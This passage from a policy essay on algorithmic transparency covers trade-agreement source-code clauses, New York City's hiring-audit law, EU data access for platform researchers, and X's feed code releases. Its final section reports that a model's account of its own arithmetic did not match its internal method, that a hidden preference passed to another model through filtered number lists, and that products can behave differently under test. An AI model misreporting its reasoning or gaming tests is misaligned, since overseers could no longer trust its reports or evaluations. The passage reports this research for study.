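| What governments may not demand as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Source code of mass-market software | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it |
| Critical infrastructure | Exempt | No specific exemption, but a general one for essential security |
| Regulators and courts | No specific exception, but governments may require changes to code so that it complies with the law | May obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |

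Neither agreement would have protected Huawei, because China belongs to neither. Both also exclude government procurement, so a state can still insist on seeing the code of software it buys.

Critics say the USMCA clause could block audits of AI systems. The exception covers a "specific" investigation or inspection, which might not include a rule requiring every developer of a high-risk system to submit its code before release. It also names regulators and courts, but not independent researchers or private auditors. Defenders reply that "inspection" and "examination" are broad enough to cover routine supervision, and that auditors can often work from test results and documents, which the clause does not protect. It is also doubtful whether a model's parameters count as source code or as an algorithm expressed in it.

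Nevada's gambling rules illustrate the uncertainty. A Canadian slot machine maker could argue that the USMCA forbids Nevada from requiring it to give its source code to a private laboratory. Nevada could answer that the laboratory is inspecting the code on a regulator's behalf, or rely on a general exception for public morals. Nevada has a good case, but a government planning similar rules for AI would have to weigh the risk of a trade dispute.

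Legislators can reduce that risk by letting regulators demand code only as a last resort. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Such a rule clearly fits the USMCA type of exception, but it would not give regulators the continuous access that the Banbury team had.

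American policy on these clauses has changed twice. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for one at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies, and negotiators left it out of the text they produced in July 2024. The Trump administration has since sought such promises in bilateral deals. In October 2025 Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The USMCA's first joint review, due on 1 July 2026, gave its members a chance to clarify their own clause.

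India long resisted such commitments but accepted one in its July 2025 agreement with Britain, before the EU deal whose text appeared in February 2026. In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was considering security rules that would require smartphone makers to let government-approved laboratories examine their source code. Apple, Samsung and other manufacturers objected, and the government denied proposing any such requirement.

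## New York City: the dropped source code bill and the hiring audit law

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of any program they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would have had to publish the code without waiting for a request, unlike in France, where government source code became a public record in 2016 but someone has to ask for it. They would also have had to run the programs on data submitted by members of the public and return the results, according to NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017).

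The testing service might have been more useful than publishing the code. A lawyer could have submitted two invented families that differed only in their address and compared the results. The French journalists who tested the welfare score on invented households first had to obtain the code and work out what its variables meant. A testing service would also have worked for a model whose parameters are stored apart from its code. But cheats could have kept submitting invented answers until they got the result they wanted.

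*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history by researchers and campaigners who wanted disclosure, says that Vacca could not tell constituents how the city's systems had reached decisions about them. Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017) reports that he also drew inspiration from ProPublica's investigation of racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants.

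The committee held a hearing in October, the same month a federal judge unsealed the code of the city's DNA program. City officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written and warned that publication would expose city systems to attack and help people game them. Most members of the public who spoke supported the bill. Technology companies objected to revealing proprietary information. Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, attributes the loss of the source code clause to pressure from vendors.

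A later, much weaker draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of the city's decision systems and their purposes, with either a plan for releasing technical details or an explanation of why the city could not. The administration rejected that too. Its worries about security and people gaming the systems were reasonable objections to publishing code, but they hardly apply to a list of what each system is for.

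On 7 December the committee replaced all the bill's disclosure duties with a task force. The Council approved the new version 47 to 0 four days later, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who joined the task force, argued that transparency is not the same as releasing source code. She was right, but the Council had not required agencies to disclose anything in place of the code. Bunnell thinks the city gave up too easily, since New York is the largest customer many of these vendors will ever have. He concedes that insisting on public code might have driven some vendors away, even from New York.

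### What the task force saw

The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six topics, including how people could get an explanation of a decision, how the city should check its systems for discrimination, and what technical information the public should see. The law did not require the city to follow the recommendations or to disclose proprietary information, even to the task force.

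City officials chaired the group, which spent much of its first year trying to agree on what an automated decision system was. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that helped an agency make a decision, potentially including a spreadsheet. Members from outside government repeatedly asked which systems the city used. In April 2019 the chair told the Council that the city did not plan to produce a list, and the task force's leaders admitted that it had not reviewed any city systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group, then compiled its own chart of known systems from press reports and public documents.

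The members eventually saw presentations on four systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Their November 2019 report recommended a central body to guide agencies, set reporting standards and educate the public. Bunnell writes that the report properly answered only one of the six questions and that the city could have produced the same recommendations without a task force. A city spokesperson told MuckRock that it showed "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations" (*With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*).

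Bunnell's count is a little harsh, because the task force did say in its report that the central body should work out how to respond when a system harmed a particular group. But the Council had asked for the procedure itself, and the task force mostly recommended that another body write one. On the day the report came out, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer.

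Under a later law, Local Law 35, the city now publishes an annual report listing its algorithmic tools. In August 2026, nine years after Vacca's bill, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, found that the city still relied on agencies to say which AI tools they used, so the list is complete only if every agency reports all of its tools. City & State (2026) reports that the city had by then drafted definitions and begun assessing risks, but some of the assessments were voluntary.

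### Which hiring tools the law covers

The Council next turned to private employers. Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on hiring software in early 2020, and the Council passed it in late 2021 as Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection took until April 2023 to finish the rules and began enforcing them that July. No other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial hiring software.

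If an employer uses a covered tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion, the law requires an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year and the employer to post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The law does not require anyone to disclose the tool's code.

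DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. But an employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, obliges it to agree, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of how employers responded to the law.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If it means one tool, fines for a year of breaking the law would total at most $547,500 per tool.

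The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two companies rent the same software. The first gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35 percent and work history 25 percent, so the law covers it. The second gives the score 35 percent and the interview 40 percent, and never lets the score overrule its managers, so it doesn't need an audit. An applicant to both companies would be scored by the same software, and outsiders can't see the percentages.

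The rules also exclude some crude programs. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) notes that the definition applies only where the computer helps set the weights. If a programmer deliberately entered discriminatory weights by hand, the tool would fall outside the law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Vendors and large employers had lobbied for narrow definitions, arguing that the law was too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to delete the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to excuse themselves, but the words stayed.

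### What an impact ratio measures

The audit centres on one calculation, which the auditor repeats for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them.

```
impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group
```

"Selected" can mean getting the job or moving to the next stage. If the tool selects 20 percent of women and 30 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

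American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. Local Law 144 does not adopt that threshold or any other. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.67 has complied with the law and can keep using the tool unchanged. A federal agency or a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination case, but the city's law does not require anyone to investigate it.

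The ratio can hide a large difference when a tool passes most applicants. If it passes 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the ratio is 0.89, yet the tool rejects women twice as often as men. When there are few applicants, the ratio can exaggerate a small difference. If an employer has ten applicants of each sex and the tool selects three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

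The department therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids publishing meaningless figures, but it also excludes the groups that employers see least often. Wright and colleagues found that audit reports omitted 20 percent of their ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous people.

The audit does not cover age, disability or religion. A New York audit would therefore not have tested for age bias in the tutoring company iTutorGroup's software, which automatically rejected older applicants. The company settled over the software in 2023, in what Wright and colleagues describe as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias.

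Auditors also don't have to check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. The published figures may not describe the employer's own applicants well, because an employer can combine its data with data from the vendor's other customers. No law requires a similar report on human recruiters, so an applicant who reads an alarming ratio cannot tell whether a person would treat her more fairly.

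### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a determined job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
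|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

Nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95 percent of these employers with missing reports were breaking the law. An employer might use no hiring software, or might use it but have decided that the law does not apply. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It could also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

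The students found 18 reports among the 391 employers, but the compliance rate depends on how many of those employers used covered tools. It would be 90 percent if 20 did and 9 percent if 200 did. The replies to Consumer Reports did little to narrow this range, because 23 of the 26 employers that answered said the law did not apply to them, and the law lets employers decide that for themselves.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest requiring employers to send their reports to a central archive. They acknowledge that the present wording may encourage employers to rely less on the software. But an employer can get the same exemption just by describing its decisions differently.

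The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, and the results looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

That choice can make financial sense, because a bad ratio could help a plaintiff win far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had posted ratios below 0.8 for two groups and taken the report down before their study began. The employer did not answer their questions. The auditors' estimate is hard to check, and some auditors sell services for fixing biased tools. But the published reports contain almost no bad results, which is what one would expect if employers withheld the bad ones.

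### How auditors got their numbers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out wrong but has to be made before the others.

The auditors' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law makes employers responsible for complying, but vendors often hold the records. Some vendors resisted sharing them, citing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made access harder. Although source code had been dropped from the mandate, vendors made similar secrecy arguments to protect records of what their tools had done.

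Auditors also had wide freedom to choose which records to test. One said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". Some employers did not record their applicants' sex or ethnicity, so auditors guessed them from names, although the rules prohibit this. One client assumed that half its applicants were women, because women make up about half the country. If an employer assumes the same about the people its tool selects, the impact ratio will be 1 whatever the tool does.

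Nevada registers the laboratories that test slot machines and can punish them for signing false certificates. New York City has no such system for hiring auditors. The law requires them to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer chooses and pays them. Some auditors also sold advice on reducing bias to the clients they audited, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. A few employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit because they thought that department counted as independent.

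Auditors did report some benefits in the interviews. One described clients who went through denial and despair before accepting that their software might be biased. Another said that an audit gave a company's wider staff a document they could discuss and a reason to think they had a say in how the company used AI. These are auditors' impressions of their own work, and they don't show that applicants were treated more fairly.

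### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The most detailed account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consultancy that advises employers on the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

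The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. One company could account for several of these, but the gap is still too large to be explained by differences of opinion. The department had an official workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither.

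Publication helped here because a second reader could find what the first had missed. But the faults were in the audits and how employers published them, and the Comptroller's findings do not show which hiring tools were biased. The department had also chosen its 32 companies from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. Companies therefore exposed themselves to inspection by posting an audit and could avoid this review by posting nothing.

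The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because so few complaints could reach the department. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations.

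The department refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding offenders that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found, though it might look into some. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could start checking silent employers without a new law.

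### Has any tool changed?

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, to comply with the law. That decision did not involve a published audit. The employer that took down its unfavourable report may also have stopped using the tool in New York, or may only have hidden the result. Neither the two academic studies nor the accounts of the Comptroller's audit identify a tool that anyone repaired or withdrew because of a published audit.

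Some vendors may have quietly fixed biased models. Auditors do advise clients on reducing bias, and a vendor would have little reason to announce what had been wrong with its model. The city keeps no central archive of the reports, so outsiders cannot easily follow a tool's ratios from year to year. Even a rising ratio would be ambiguous, since the vendor might have improved the tool or the auditor might have chosen different data.

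In 2026 the New York City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). Illinois has taken a more direct approach, and since 1 January 2026 its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has explicitly prohibited using it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

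## Online platforms: data access under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, such as Instagram, TikTok, X and Google Search. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services meet this threshold and enforces the rules against them. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to the list, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

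The Act gives several groups of outsiders the right to different kinds of information, but it does not make platforms publish their source code. Much of this information is meant to expose "systemic risks", harms to society that come from a platform's design or use, such as the spread of illegal content or interference in elections.

| Who gets access | What they can get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
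| Researchers | Data that anyone can see on the service, such as posts and view counts | The platform |
| Vetted researchers | Non-public data, such as posts that users have reported | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance, and an explanation of how an algorithm is designed, how it works and how the company tests it | The Commission or that same national regulator |
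| Commission investigators | Internal documents, interviews, inspections of offices, and access to databases and algorithms | The Commission |

Researchers have been able to request public data since August 2023. The vetted route opened in October 2025.

### One request for TikTok's data

*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened to a data access application that two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities filed on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, and for material that outsiders could not see, including reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

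The team applied through the Dutch regulator, which could only give an opinion. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the decision was up to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator's guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also show that they need the requested data for the requested period, study a systemic risk in the EU, and publish their results free of charge.

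On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after the team applied, the Irish regulator refused the application on five of the seven conditions, although two team members had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because it had sent documents in a language other than English or Irish. It had also said too little about its commercial independence, its security, its need for the data, and how it would publish results without exposing personal information.

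If the regulator had approved the application, the Act would have required four more steps.

1. The regulator sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and how the researchers will get access to it.
2. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it does not have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
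3. The regulator has 15 days to decide whether to change the request. If TikTok is still unhappy, it can ask for mediation.
4. TikTok provides the data. The regulator can end the access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a bid for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start. They are right that such data needs strict safeguards, since reported posts can include abuse of identifiable people. But a translated letter would have fixed the first fault, and a team that has waited 80 working days for an answer must then apply again.

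### Forty-nine applications

National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data. A Commission official said that month no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

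Four months later, on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved a single application, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. By then the route had been open for almost eleven months, and no study could yet have used it.

Part of the delay comes from Ireland's workload. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, when its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asked 116 researchers about their plans (*Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). Regulators also question applicants over several rounds before they consider approval. A researcher who wants to compare TikTok with Instagram has to make two applications.

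Researchers must also work out which data to request. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but the EU's detailed rules don't require the catalogues to be complete. Researchers may request data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that it exists. Weller said the catalogues were still superficial.

The platforms are not to blame for most of this. They can object only after a regulator has approved an application, so by September 2026 they had not yet been able to object on trade-secret grounds. Nobody knows how often they will do so or how regulators will respond.

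### X and the price of public data

The public-data route has a longer record, much of it concerning X. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes what the Commission found in the company's internal documents. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. Later, three employees worked on them part-time. In May 2024, X accepted 4.7 percent of applications. It rejected people for living outside the EU, although the Act allows them to apply, and steered rejected applicants towards a paid subscription. It offered approved researchers the same data that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

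In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The rest was for misleading users with blue check marks that anyone could buy, and for an inadequate public archive of advertisements. The decision was confidential, but a committee of the US Congress put a copy online in January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025), and the Commission published its own version in May.

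X argued that it had struck a reasonable balance between researchers' access and its own legitimate interests before the Commission had issued guidance. This is a fair defense in some of the disputes, such as whether a researcher needs to belong to an institution, but it does not explain why X left applicants without a reply for more than a month while demanding that they answer its questions within two weeks.

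In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Act's data access rules. X promised free access, faster decisions, and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (copy it automatically from the site). The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the Commission clarified several points in response and gave X six months to carry out the plan before an outside audit. Samuel's *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (2026) points out that X is also challenging the fine in court, so a judgment could still change what access it must give researchers.

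Researchers' experience varies greatly between platforms. In another set of conference notes, Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Samuel writes that a tracker run by researchers shows nobody getting direct access from X. Both can be true, because X repeatedly asked further questions of many applicants it had not rejected.

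Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, got data from X by suing. It wanted to look for coordinated manipulation on the platform around Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, but X refused to provide the data. On 17 February a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide it without quotas until the end of June. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately. The group had lost an earlier case, about German elections, because it waited too long to go to court.

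The judges held that researchers have a right to public data that they can enforce themselves, and that they can sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. They rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that the group was an activist organisation. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), the winning side's account, acknowledges that the ruling does not bind other German courts.

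### What the research tools leave out

Researchers who do get access may receive much less than an ordinary user sees. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report a test of the tools Meta and TikTok offer for public data. The researchers set up fake accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and recorded everything Instagram and TikTok sent to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the official tools.

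Meta's tool could not supply 49 percent of the Instagram posts, because it excluded accounts with too few followers. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 percent of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was roughly double for political posts. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends about a post, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they had labelled a post or shown it to fewer people.

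These gaps can ruin a study. Suppose 100 false posts about an election circulate, and the platform removes 40 of them after each has had a million views. A researcher who later uses the official tool will find only the other 60. She will miss 40 million views and won't be able to tell how long the platform took to remove the posts.

The percentages describe what the test accounts saw, and real users' feeds may differ. But the method is a good one. It compares what the owner hands over with what the system actually delivered, which is something like a build match for data. It worked only because the researchers had collected their own copy. X's promise on scraping could therefore prove more useful than its promise of free data, provided X doesn't block researchers by technical means.

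Bekavac and Palmieri want X's audit to make the same comparison, but it may not. Under the Act, platforms already pay outside firms to audit them every year, and these auditors have mostly checked procedures. X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*, this brought the number of platforms with such findings to four: X, TikTok, and Meta's Facebook and Instagram. The Commission also accepted binding commitments on data access from the shopping site AliExpress.

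### Privacy and trade secrets

Platforms say their data is sensitive and researchers might handle it carelessly. They can point to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from a University of Cambridge researcher, who had collected it through a personality quiz. Platforms risk penalties under EU privacy law if they share too much data and under the DSA if they share too little. After the October findings, TikTok asked regulators to clarify how to reconcile the two laws, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

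Researchers reply that platforms sell much the same data to companies. X can't plausibly call posts too sensitive for a university if it will sell them to anyone who pays $5,000 a month. This is a strong answer for public data, but X does not sell reported posts or records of what each user watched, and the slow vetting procedure has a real purpose for these. Deleted posts are the hardest case, because a teenager who deletes an embarrassing video has a good claim to be left alone, but researchers studying illegal content most need the posts that a platform took down.

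Platforms can also limit disclosure by interpreting "data" narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the Act never defines "data", so companies take it to mean predefined sets of anonymised numbers. On that reading, the moderation guidelines the Dutch team requested might not count. They might also be a trade secret, and publishing them in full could help people evade them. But a vetted researcher could read them in confidence and publish only her conclusions, much as an expert does under a protective order.

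Disclosure has also had a downside for researchers that owners rarely mention. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues write that the House Judiciary Committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, including some linked to Democracy Reporting International. The United States has imposed sanctions on several people and organisations involved with the Act. X's lawyers told the Berlin court that the Hungarian study was a way to interfere in the election.

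### Twitter's code, and then X's

X has twice published code for its "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user, though no law required it to. The first release came on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter.

The 2023 system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, roughly half of them from accounts she did not follow. A neural network with about 48 million parameters estimated how likely she was to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. The program then multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. Twitter published the weights, which included these:

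```
score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(retweet) + 13.5 × P(reply)
        - 369 × P(report) + ...
```

Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes, weighted at 0.5, and replies, weighted at 13.5, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.135, or 0.185. If she has a 4 percent chance of liking a political jibe and a 3 percent chance of replying to it, the jibe scores 0.02 + 0.405, or 0.425, and ranks above the photo. If replies and likes had equal weight, the photo would rank higher.

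Readers also learned that the code, by default, quadrupled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for their followers and doubled them for everyone else. It also recorded whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used these labels only to track statistics, and the company deleted the labels the same day. Six weeks earlier, the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Readers found no such boost in the published code, but Twitter could have removed it before publication or kept it in a setting elsewhere.

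The release did reveal one fault. The system lowered an account's reputation when other people blocked, muted or reported it, so a coordinated group could suppress someone's posts. A public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2023-29218 and records that people had already exploited it. Some users had suspected this before the code showed how it worked.

In January 2026 X published the code of a new system built on the same technology as Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The system relies on a large model that uses each user's history to predict what they are likely to do. X removed most of the hand-written rules that readers had examined in 2023.

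| | Twitter, March 2023 | X, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from candidate posts to feed | Mostly published | Mostly published |
| Weights for likes, replies and so on | Published | Withheld |
| Parameters of the trained model | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld |
| Proof that the code was in use | None | None |

The newer release was therefore less informative, even though the code was tidier. It shows that the program still adds up weighted probabilities, but a reader can't tell whether the photo or the jibe would rank higher because, as with the invented lender, the numbers that determine the result are stored elsewhere. A build match was also impossible in 2023 because Twitter had left out files needed to compile the whole system.

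Black-box studies have revealed much more about what the feed does to people. Smitha Milli and colleagues ran one in February 2023, weeks before the first release. They showed 806 users posts from their own algorithmic feeds and posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. The weight on replies is a plausible explanation, since people often reply to things that annoy them, but the study could not test it. Researchers could not have learned the result from the code alone.

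A larger experiment, published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative views on some political questions. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither team needed X's cooperation, but both needed volunteers, and neither could identify which part of the program was responsible.

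### What regulators have obtained

The Commission can demand information that X does not publish. In January 2025, it ordered the company to provide internal documents about its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and to preserve later documents until the end of the year. In January 2026, days after the second code release, it extended its investigation to the new Grok-based feed. The public cannot judge what these demands produced because the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains.

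Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the EU told TikTok in November 2026 to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. Part of the case came from the annual risk reports that the Act requires Meta to write. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four reports. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 percent of Meta's worldwide annual turnover.

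## What outsiders can inspect of frontier AI models today

When X published the code of its new feed in January 2026, it withheld the trained model that ranks the posts. The trained part is nearly the whole product in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. If a law demanded these models' "source code", the term could mean any of six things.

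| Part | What an inspector can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | How the developer turned data into a model, and which answers it rewarded | What the model learned |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input the inspector chooses, and which internal signals matter | A readable statement of what it will do |
| Training data | Illegal or private material, and test questions that leaked into training | What the model took from the data |
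| System instructions | Orders in plain language that the company adds to each conversation | Whether the model follows them |
| Safeguards | Which requests the company's filters block, and in which products | Attacks nobody has tried |
| Internal records | Tests, incidents and uses that the company has not published | Whatever the company did not measure |

Programmers have published programs of a few hundred lines that will run a finished large language model once somebody supplies the weights. Nearly all the model's behaviour comes from those weights, and there may be a trillion of them. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years and would probably not explain the model's behaviour. A single weight usually has no meaning of its own, unlike the numbers in France's welfare score, each of which belonged to a named fact such as a recent divorce.

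Researchers can still learn from a model's weights by experimenting on them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals carried a rough estimate of the total, another carried the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. They wrote that their tools gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An inspector therefore can't rely on a model's explanation of how it reached an answer, and may not be able to get a better one by studying the weights.

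People can read training data and still miss what matters in it. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, so a reader would have found no mention of owls, and then trained another copy of the same base model on the lists. After this training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from about 12 percent.

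System instructions are much easier to read. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and started publishing them. After Grok praised Hitler that July, readers soon found a line in the published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted the line but later blamed a separate set of outdated instructions, so the published text may not have been the cause.

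Inspectors can often learn things from safeguards and internal records that they could not learn from the model itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic's risk report of that month disclosed that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. An inspector with only the weights would not have found the gap, because the filter is a separate program.

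### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Because weights are so hard to interpret, most outside checks of frontier models test their behavior. But a product can behave differently when tested than in normal use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

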